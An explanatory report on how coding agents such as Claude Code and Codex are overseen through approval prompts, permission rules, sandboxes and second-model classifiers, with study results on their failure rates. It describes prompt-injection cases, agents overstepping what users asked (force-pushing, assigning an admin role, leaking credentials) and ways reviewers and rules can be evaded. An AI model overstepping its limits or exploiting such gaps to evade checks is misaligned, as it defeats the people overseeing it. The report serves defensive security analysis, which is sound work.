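Security warnings had this problem long before agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when they resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. But Akhawe and Felt reported in 2013 that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. An agent's prompt is also harder to judge than most of these warnings, because the information a person needs may have appeared several steps earlier.

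Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and published the results in November. They found little sign that developers who review code carefully are also more careful than others about reviewing an agent's actions. They asked about seven types of action, including running privileged commands and reading files that contain secrets. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

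Wu and colleagues suggest that code and actions require different kinds of checking. A reviewer can return to a finished code change, while someone answering an approval prompt has to predict what an action will do, in the middle of other work. The action's effects may also never appear in the code, since an agent can read a secret or delete data and still produce a good code change.

Awareness of the risks was not associated with closer review either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers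 who inspected diffs (line-by-line records of code changes) were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

In the survey, the share of developers who said they often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. Developers were therefore somewhat more careful with sensitive files. These figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

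Some evidence that habits change over time comes from code review, which is a different task from approving actions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents, using 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the later half. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

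Agents may have written better code by the end of the period, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of quality. They think habit is the more likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Approval of code written by people fell in the same repositories over the period, so there was no general move towards leniency. However, the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues attribute this to longer queues, but their data do not include the time people spent reading.

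Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily help, even if habit is the problem. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. These participants received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those asked to approve every action, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach.

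The weak results came mostly from the prompts that remained. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. Participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the agent was already acting. The groups differed in several ways, so Yan could not isolate the cause, but people did not answer the remaining prompts better when there were fewer of them.

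### When the prompt and the action differ

Even a person who reads every prompt is protected only if the prompt matches what happens next. This match, called approval integrity, can fail because the description is false, an accurately described command has further effects, or something changes after the person approves.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) focuses on approval requests that misdescribe the action. Some coding agents write the summary that the user reads before approving an action. If planted text takes over such an agent, the agent can describe something harmless while requesting something else, or bury the dangerous part in so much text that the user never reaches it. The security company Checkmarx published this class of attack in 2025 as "Lies-in-the-Loop". According to Weng, the vendors who received the report considered the attack outside the threats their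 products were meant to handle.

An approval prompt can show a command accurately without showing its effect on the user's files, as happened in 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. A short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared 111 approval records with what happened when the command or tool ran, using six broad types of effect, such as changing files or contacting the network. In 40 cases, the record left out at least one type of effect. General knowledge of what such commands do reduced the number to 17, and the project's configuration files reduced it to 13. Many of the cases were artificial tests, but records also left out effects in 10 of 11 runs on real public projects. In those runs, general knowledge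 and configuration files together filled in all the missing types.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why closer attention can't always solve the problem. Suppose two projects use the same build command. In one, the build script only writes a local file; in the other, it also contacts an outside server. If the prompt contains only the command, the requests look identical, so no person or program can reliably allow the first and refuse the second. The reviewer needs more information or has to treat both as risky. None of the 40 gaps met Zhang and colleagues' full test for tying an approval to the exact circumstances and the resulting run, so they are evidence of incomplete records, not of 40 proven security failures.

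The effect of a call can also change after the user approves it but before it runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for this. For example, if the mail assistant's user approves a message to a mailing list and someone joins the list before the message is sent, the same call reaches a person the user never considered.

Failures of this kind have occurred in released products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examines 17 security advisories for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did more than the approval had named, displayed or recorded, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change to something it depended on, such as a script, a configuration entry or a policy. The paper includes only advisories that fit the problem, so the count doesn't indicate how common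 the problem is.

Weng's remedy borrows from digital signatures and from the hardware devices that people use to approve cryptocurrency payments. In both, a trusted component displays the transaction, so the less trusted software that requested it can't misrepresent it. For agents, Weng sets four conditions:

1. A trusted program outside the agent describes the action, based on the action itself and not on the agent's account of it.
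2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads credentials and whether it destroys anything irreversibly.
3. The person reads and answers the prompt through a channel that the agent can neither alter nor answer.
4. The approval permits that exact action and no other.

Software can enforce the fourth condition with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. When the user approves the schedule email, the harness computes a hash of the recipient and the text. It computes the hash again just before sending, and refuses to send the email if the two differ. Weng's prototype refused all three substituted actions in a small test. The check works only if the agent can't bypass it, which the prototype assumes but doesn't enforce.

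Several other designs also tie an approval to the action that runs. *Approval Laundering* (2026), which is separate from Zhang and colleagues' similarly titled paper, proposes an authenticated token that links one human approval to one action. It also describes the Verifiable Action Card, which shows the pending action in a part of the browser that the agent cannot imitate, then compares details such as the recipient and amount again when the action is sent.

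Existing frameworks vary in how strictly they tie an approval to a specific action. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each decision to a particular call and a fingerprint of its arguments. LangChain matches approvals to pending calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every pending action once the user confirms. When the tool runs, neither LangChain nor OpenHands checks whether the approval policy or the outside world has changed since the approval.

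A fingerprint of the call can't detect a change in the outside world, such as a new member on a mailing list, so the harness also has to recheck the circumstances. EffectGuard, the system in *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, does a dry run of risky actions and treats the user's approval as covering the effect as well as the call. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that publishes a makeup quiz. The approval lists the student, the opening and closing times, and a fingerprint of the questions. It also lists two preconditions, that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished.

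Describing a command's effects more completely tends to produce more approval prompts. Zhang and colleagues built a system that reads a project's configuration, predicts a command's effects and adds them to the record before the decision. In a test on 17 workflows, this reduced missing effects from 10 to 3. But its approval policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, often when the extra check revealed nothing new. A stricter rule for when to prompt would have required another approval in only 7 cases, but it would have missed two of the seven workflows that had effects beyond those implied by the command.

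Weng's prototype faces the same trade-off because it lets a list of trusted tools run without a prompt. In a test on 1,330 known ways of abusing ordinary software tools, it let 10% through without a warning, all of them through trusted tools. In a test on 28,798 examples of normal commands, it asked for approval 96% of the time and labelled 87% as impossible to inspect, mostly because the tool was not on the list. Those examples don't reflect how often people use each command, so the rate in daily work could be lower. A longer list would reduce the number of prompts but let more abuse through without a warning. Shortening the list would add prompts, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after the first 50.

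## Which actions can fixed rules and sandboxes safely let through?

People judge approval requests poorly when almost all of them are harmless, so one remedy is to stop asking about the harmless ones. Permission rules settle routine cases in advance, and a sandbox limits the damage an action can do, so fewer actions need a decision. Neither uses a language model, so text planted in what the agent reads can't get them to make an exception, although it can still steer the agent towards something they already permit.

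### How a rule matches a call

A permission rule names a tool and often adds a pattern for the contents of the call. In Claude Code, a rule can cover every shell command, only those that begin with "git log", or edits to files in one folder. Each rule allows matching calls, denies them, or asks the user to approve them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces these rules itself and doesn't rely on the model. Writing "never publish code" in the agent's instructions changes what the agent tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows it to do.

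Matching is easy when a call has simple, separate fields. The mail assistant's harness can compare the recipient with the boss's address and get a definite answer. A shell command is much harder to match because it is a small program that can chain several operations, each of which can be written in many ways.

Codex compares the words of a command with the prefix in each rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. When a command joins several simple ones, Codex splits it and checks each part, so a rule that allows the first part doesn't let the second part through. When a command uses more advanced features, such as variables or loops, Codex doesn't try to interpret it and checks the whole script as one unit. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.

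Even careful matching checks only the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule in Claude Code applies to the form of a command that the model usually produces, and is not a security boundary around the program. For example, a rule against reading a secrets file blocks the built-in file tools and common shell commands that name the file, but it doesn't stop a script from opening the file.

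It's safer to list what may run than what may not, because an allow pattern that is too narrow causes an unnecessary prompt, while a deny pattern that is too narrow may let an unwanted call run. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access on permission instead of exclusion for much the same reason.

Some products also sort calls by the type of effect. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent that labels each call safe, destructive or unknown, partly from annotations that come with the tool, so a wrong annotation can produce a wrong decision. "Safe" here mostly means read-only, but read-only calls can still lead to harm. The mail assistant, for example, encounters a planted invitation by reading the calendar. Cline's *Permission Handling*, which covers a development kit for building agents, suggests automatically approving read-only tools, including those that fetch web pages. But a fetched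 page can contain planted text, and an agent can leak private data in the address it requests.

### When rules conflict or none applies

Suppose a developer allows every git command but adds an ask rule for "git push", which sends code to a server. When the agent tries to push, both rules match. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so it asks. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes the same order in Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent. Docker's agent checks allow rules before ask rules, so the same two rules would let the push run without a prompt.

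| Product | Order of precedence | When no rule matches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Deny, ask, allow | It asks, except about actions it recognizes as read-only |
| Zed | Built-in blocks, deny, ask, allow | It asks |
| Docker's agent | Deny, allow, ask | It runs read-only tools and asks about the rest |
| Cline's development kit | One policy per tool | It runs the tool |

Cline's default is the riskiest when something changes. If a developer adds a payment tool and forgets to write a policy for it, the agent can make payments without asking. In the same situation, Zed would ask for approval. But Zed users can change the default to "allow", and the remaining built-in blocks only stop the terminal tool from deleting critical folders, such as the user's home directory.

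Docker's users can replace the default with one of four modes. "Strict" asks about every call that no rule allows, and "balanced" runs safe calls and asks about the rest. "Restricted", meant for unattended work, runs safe calls and refuses the rest. "Autonomous" runs every call that no rule denies, including those covered by ask rules in the agent's configuration file. An agent's author can make "autonomous" the default in that file, which a user may have downloaded from the internet. The user's own settings take priority, but a user who has never chosen a mode gets the author's choice.

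The rules themselves need protection. Codex loads a project's own rules only after the user has marked the project as trusted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, and those settings could launch a program. Anthropic fixed the flaws by waiting to read the project's settings until the user accepts the trust prompt.

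Products also handle exceptions differently. In Claude Code, a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule, because precedence doesn't depend on how specific a rule is. For file access in Codex, a rule for a more specific path overrides a broader one, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, so a user can block a documents folder but allow the agent to work in one subfolder. Either convention can work, but an administrator who assumes the wrong one may block necessary files or expose private ones.

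### How the Codex sandbox works

A harness applies permission rules before a command runs, based on little more than the command's text. The operating system enforces a sandbox while the command runs, so the limits hold even if the command does more than its name suggests. Any program the command starts inherits the same limits. Zed's *Sandboxing* justifies using a sandbox on these grounds, because permission rules are "of limited use" when an agent tries to run a complicated script.

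Codex users can set the sandbox and the approval policy separately, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. They can turn off all approval prompts and keep the sandbox, and Codex then does what it can within the sandbox's limits. "Full access" removes both the sandbox and the prompts.

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug, and the fix needs a new library. With the usual settings for a version-controlled project, the task might go like this:

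1. Codex reads the project's files without asking. It can also read almost any other file on the computer.
2. It edits files in the workspace, which consists of the project folder and some temporary folders. Inside the workspace, the folders that hold the version history and Codex's own configuration stay read-only.
3. It runs the project's tests. The test program has the same limits as Codex's other commands.
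4. It tries to download the library, but commands have no network access by default. Codex asks for permission to go beyond the sandbox.
5. The developer approves the request once, approves that type of action for the session, or refuses. Codex can also send such requests to a second model instead.

The read-only folders in step 2 stop an agent from loosening its own restrictions. Claude Code's sandbox has similar protections, and Anthropic explains that a command able to edit the protected files could grant itself permissions or add a program that runs outside the sandbox.

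Fixed rules can allow network access to some destinations and block others. OpenAI (2026) describes how the company configures Codex for its own staff. Commands can reach expected destinations but not blocked ones, and an unfamiliar domain requires approval. Web searches use OpenAI's stored index instead of live pages, which gives an attacker less opportunity to plant text. Staff can let the agent write to their usual development folders, but they can't give it full access because administrators have ruled that out.

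A sandbox can eliminate most permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. Both figures measure convenience, since they count avoided prompts rather than harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

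Limits on network access and limits on writing files depend on each other. By default, sandboxed commands in Codex and Claude Code can read most of the computer, and in Claude Code this includes files with credentials. A misled agent could send those credentials out if its network access weren't limited. Anthropic notes that without a limit on writing, the agent could alter other software on the machine and get network access that way.

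Claude Code's sandbox, like Codex's, covers shell commands but not MCP servers. Claude Code's built-in file tools also run outside the sandbox. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* tells staff that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads. Codex can also write a build script inside its sandbox that the developer later runs outside it, with full access to the computer. OpenAI advises users to treat changes to such files as sensitive.

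### Why allowing Python allows almost anything

Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" therefore permits any program the agent can write, including one that deletes files, reads secrets or contacts a server, while a rule that allows "git log" only permits viewing a project's history. Allowing Python also undermines deny rules, because an agent that is denied a particular download tool, for example, can use Python to download the same thing.

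Package managers have the same problem because they can run scripts that a project defines, as do some development tools that exist only to launch other programs. A broad allow rule covering such commands would let them bypass Anthropic's approval classifier, so Claude Code disables these rules in the mode that uses the classifier. Anthropic concedes that any list of such rules will be incomplete.

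Python is much less dangerous inside a sandbox, where a script can write only to the workspace and has no network access. It doesn't need an allow rule there. But in Codex, an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. In Claude Code, an allow rule also approves retrying a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside, unless the user has disabled such retries. A developer who adds an allow rule for Python to avoid a few prompts may therefore also be letting the agent run Python outside the sandbox.

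Broad rules are easy to create. Claude Code gives users an option to skip approval for similar commands in future, and Codex sometimes suggests a prefix to allow. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with all checks off.

Anthropic published figures for Claude Code as of June 2026:

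| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Had a rule for an interpreter such as Python | 43% |
| Users who had bypassed permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permission prompts bypassed | 25% |

Anthropic describes the interpreter rules as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing any command. It doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. About 48% of active users had given the agent almost unlimited use of the shell if the figures cover all active users, or about 24% if they cover only those who had written a rule. The share of users with a shell allow rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

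The 62% includes both people who turned off prompts entirely and people who permanently approved one command, which may be reasonable if that command runs tests. Some of the sessions without prompts may also have run inside containers, where Anthropic considers turning prompts off appropriate. Many users had loosened the controls, but the figures don't measure how many had exposed anything valuable.

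### Friction and upkeep

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests make users less safe. Some users switch to full access, some write rules that are far too broad, and others approve commands they don't understand. If so, a moderate control that people leave on can protect them better than a strict one they turn off.

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or give the agent full access. A sandbox with very tight limits on writing would have brought back the constant prompts.

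The usage figures fit this argument but don't prove it, because they don't record why people changed their settings. Some may have trusted the agent more as it improved. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a reason to emphasize friction, since both offer automatic review as the solution. The argument does have some direct support. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks, and some of the trouble reports described earlier came from people who had turned on automatic approval to avoid prompts.

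Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability has to be configured, and anything that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Its Claude Code documentation lists many tools that fail inside the sandbox, including Docker and most database clients. On a Mac, some cloud tools can't verify secure connections from inside it.

When a tool doesn't work in the sandbox, the usual fix is to let it run outside, with the user's full access. If the tool acts on a file in the project, the agent can rewrite that file before running the tool, so an exception for one program can become as broad as a rule that allows Python. Anthropic recommends opening one more folder or domain instead where that would be enough, but someone has to work out what the program needs.

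Designers must also choose whether an agent should stop for safety or keep working when its sandbox fails. By default, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. Codex refuses to run a command when the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits.

Building the Windows sandbox took considerable work because no existing Windows feature suited an agent that uses a developer's real files and tools. One feature was for apps that declare in advance what they need, which a coding agent can't do. Another created a disposable virtual machine, separate from the user's project, and wasn't available on home editions of Windows. The first prototype blocked the network by changing settings that a program could ignore. Wiesen considered this too weak and replaced it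 with firewall rules and separate user accounts, which require administrator rights during setup.

Stronger isolation better suits users who may not be able to judge a shell command, such as those of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Cowork therefore executes code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has chosen and any services the user connects. At first the agent also ran inside the virtual machine, so a startup failure made the whole product unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent out. The isolation also prevents companies' security software from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine.

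### Permitted actions that the user didn't want

Cowork's virtual machine also failed to stop one leak, even though its sandbox worked as designed. Its network rules had to permit Anthropic's own servers because the product depends on them. Outside researchers reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder had led the agent to upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The rules let the upload through because they checked only the destination. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain grants access to every function available there. It then restricted the connection to requests that carry the session's own token.

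That change closed one route, but the same problem arises wherever a permitted service can do more than one thing. The altered schedule email, for instance, would pass both a rule that allows messages to the boss and a sandbox that allows connections to the mail server. In Codex, a command can delete the developer's unfinished work without leaving the writable folder. The read-only version history would preserve any committed changes, which is one reason to follow OpenAI's advice to commit often.

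Fixed rules and sandboxes don't take the user's wishes into account, which can also be an advantage. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but told the agent to send out cloud credentials. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A check based on the user's wishes would not have flagged the request, because it came from the user. A sandbox that blocked the destination or kept the credentials out of reach would have stopped the leak.

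A fixed rule works well when an action is always or never acceptable, but many actions are acceptable only for some requests. In another internal case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A rule that allowed role assignments would have let this through, and a rule that denied them would have blocked the correct role too. An administrator could list the roles that an agent may assign, but a listed role might still be wrong for a particular person, so a person or an automated check has to compare the role with what the user asked for.

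## Can a second model approve actions in place of a person?

In the billing case, the approval classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, made that comparison. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked the role because it went far beyond read-only access. Unlike a fixed rule, a model can check a call against a loosely worded request, and its checks don't become less careful after 50 prompts. But it can make mistakes, and an outsider may be able to influence it with text.

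OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Many people now have such a reviewer without having chosen one. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code use auto mode by default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

### How auto mode decides

Each tool call goes through the same sequence until one step settles it:

1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules. It suspends broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, but a narrow one, such as a rule for running a project's tests, still lets the call run without review.
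2. Read-only actions and edits inside the project folder run without review, except for edits to protected files such as Claude Code's own configuration. Skipping these calls saves time, and version control lets the user inspect the edits later.
3. The remaining calls go to the classifier. They include shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and edits elsewhere on the computer. The classifier's first stage answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
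4. If the first stage flags a call, a second stage receives the same input and reasons about it before deciding. This clears most of the false alarms.
5. If the second stage also objects, the call doesn't run. The agent receives a denial and looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier applies rules written in ordinary prose, which Anthropic divides into hard and soft blocks. A hard block, such as the one on sending private data to outsiders, applies even if the user asks for the action. The user can lift a soft block by naming the exact action. An organization can add its own soft blocks, but a developer's personal exception can override them, so Anthropic tells administrators to use deny rules for anything that must never happen. Even narrow allow rules can let through a command with a harmful argument. Users can reduce this risk by sending nearly all shell commands to the classifier,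 though this means more waiting.

Anthropic has changed several details since it described the system in March 2026. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. The agent used to receive a reason for each denial, but in most sessions it now receives only the words "Blocked by classifier". The list of blocked actions has grown, but an agent may now push ordinary code changes directly to a project's main branch.

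### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to argue that an action was safe or that the user had implicitly approved it. It also withholds tool results because they can contain planted text.

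Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it was given the explanations and tool results as well, perhaps because a longer record gave the agent's framing more influence. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

Withholding results from the classifier also hides useful facts. If an agent cancels a job by number and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The same problem can occur when a deletion command's target is a variable that the agent filled from earlier output. Current versions of Claude Code block forced deletions of this kind until the agent writes out the exact path or the user names it. Claude Code also gives the classifier some facts directly. For example, before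 a command that could discard unfinished work, it checks whether the project contains any and passes on the result.

The classifier reads CLAUDE.md, which leaves a gap in this isolation because a stranger may have written the file if the project was downloaded from the internet. Anthropic doesn't let the classifier take its settings from a project's files, though, since whoever wrote a downloaded project could then add their own exceptions.

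### Sub-agents and repeated denials

Sub-agents complicate a check that relies on the user's messages. Inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the orchestrator asked for looks authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the task description before the sub-agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. It also reviews each action as the sub-agent works. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews the sub-agent's full history, in case something the sub-agent read has redirected it. If this review raises a concern, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still delivers them. Anthropic described the check on task descriptions in March, but according to its documentation, Claude Code versions before 2.1.178 didn't perform it.

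After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about the action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes. An unattended run usually has no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached these limits, but now it only refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This keeps a false alarm from ending a long task, but also gives a misled agent more chances to find a version of the action that the classifier allows.

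### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex agent works inside its sandbox without review. A second Codex agent reviews only actions that a person would otherwise have had to approve, such as running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked network address, or using an outside tool that requires approval.

Trębacz and colleagues explain why OpenAI separates the main agent from the reviewer. Training pushes the main agent to complete the user's task, so it may try to get around the approval step. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

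In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer received the 720 that needed to leave the sandbox. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the approved actions were harmful or how many of the denials were correct.

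| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands that affect only the project | Reviewed, unless a rule settles them or they are read-only | Not reviewed if the sandbox permits them |
| Edits to ordinary project files | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Agent's explanations | Withheld | Included, except for hidden reasoning |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Withheld | Included where relevant |
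| After repeated denials | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Codex's reviewer can check whether a job number came from an earlier search, because it receives tool results and can look things up itself. Planted text can also reach it through those results and lookups. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with Anthropic, and its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) leaves open how much context a reviewer should receive. Too little context hides important details, but more context increases cost, delay and the risk of prompt injection.

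Claude Code and Codex also differ in what a user can do after a denial. In Claude Code, the user can approve the blocked action by hand. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### What the tests measured

A reviewer's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches, so a recall of 90% means a false-negative rate of 10%.

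| What the test covered | Who ran it | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of auto mode | Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 0.4% of harmless calls blocked |
| Overeager actions, auto mode | Anthropic | 52 real cases | 17% missed |
| Data leaks, auto mode | Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 5.7% missed |
| Overeager actions, Auto-review | OpenAI | Synthetic cases, number unpublished | 90.3% caught |
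| Prompt injection, Auto-review | OpenAI | Synthetic cases, number unpublished | 99.3% caught |
| Attacks inserted into real coding sessions, auto mode | Apollo Research, in a pilot with Anthropic | Number unpublished | 12% missed before changes, 7% after |
| Flagged sessions, auto mode and manual approval | Anthropic | Real sessions, May and June 2026 | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4%, against 6.3% with manual approval |

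Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those cases came from real work. But there were only 52 cases, and if about nine got through, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

The second stage accounts for much of that 17%. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to about a twentieth, but it also let more of the overeager actions through.

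When dangerous calls are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most blocks false alarms. For example, if one of an agent's 10,000 tool calls is dangerous, a false-positive rate of 0.4% means the classifier blocks about 40 of the 9,999 harmless calls. Even if it also catches the dangerous one, about 40 of its 41 blocks are false alarms. A user who reviews the denials would soon learn that most of them are mistakes. The same kind of experience led people to approve permission prompts without reading them.

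At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial. False positives alone could therefore explain Anthropic's figure for the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Anthropic presents that figure as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work".

The chance of at least one miss can also grow with the number of dangerous actions an agent attempts. Suppose it attempts five, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each. The chance of at least one miss is then 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. Real errors are probably not independent. If the classifier misreads a vague request as permission, it may allow all five actions for the same reason. If its errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of a miss would be only 17%, but any miss would let all five actions through.

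OpenAI's 99.3% figure covers injected attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to actions the reviewer rated as too minor to block, and researchers often agreed with those ratings.

These numbers don't support ranking the two products. Anthropic's overeager cases were real and OpenAI's were synthetic, and each company decided for itself what counted as dangerous. The products also review different things. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which suggests a false-positive rate of about 0.9%. That is higher than Anthropic's 0.4%, but it covers only requests to leave the sandbox, a small share of all actions. The snapshot's seven denials in 10,000 actions would make Codex look better, partly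 because no reviewer examined harmful actions inside the sandbox.

Apollo Research, an outside company, spent two weeks testing Anthropic's classifier. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo Research then repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. This suggests that the changes did more than fix the attacks Apollo Research had shared. The percentages come from Anthropic, since Apollo Research's own account contains no results. Apollo Research also offers such tests to other developers, so both companies had some interest in a successful outcome.

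### Mistaking a related request for consent

Anthropic examined the overeager actions that the classifier missed and found that it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which replaces the shared history on the server with the agent's version. The classifier took the request as permission, although cleaning up a pull request doesn't have to involve overwriting history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

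Anthropic's current rules require the user's message to describe the exact action. For example, the user has to ask the agent to "force-push this branch", because a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push. The March version already contained similar instructions, but the classifier still made these mistakes. Anthropic tried other wordings and found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A stricter reading of consent would also stop actions the user wanted but hadn't spelled out.

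Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness in April. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, they wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the extent or the risk was not. Of the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Making it stricter would have added to an already high number of false alarms, so leniency was not its only problem. Ji and colleagues don't think their results contradict Anthropic's, because they chose hard cases on purpose and ordinary requests are usually clearer. Anthropic has also made improvements since the test.

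No request can authorize the few kinds of action that are hard-blocked, so the system doesn't need to determine whether the user consented to them. For all other actions, consent becomes harder to determine as tasks get longer. Apollo Research asks what it means for a user to authorize an action when an agent works for hours or days, since asking the user again at every step would bring back the interruptions that auto mode removes.

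A user can also withhold consent in advance, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier then blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it is lost if the harness drops that message when condensing a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule where the user needs certainty.

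### Harm that the reviewer never encounters

The classifier can't catch harm in calls it doesn't review. In Ji and colleagues' test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When these edits are counted, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions. The miss rate was highest in cleanup tasks, at 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often edited the files that recorded a system's state, which could have the same effect as running the command.

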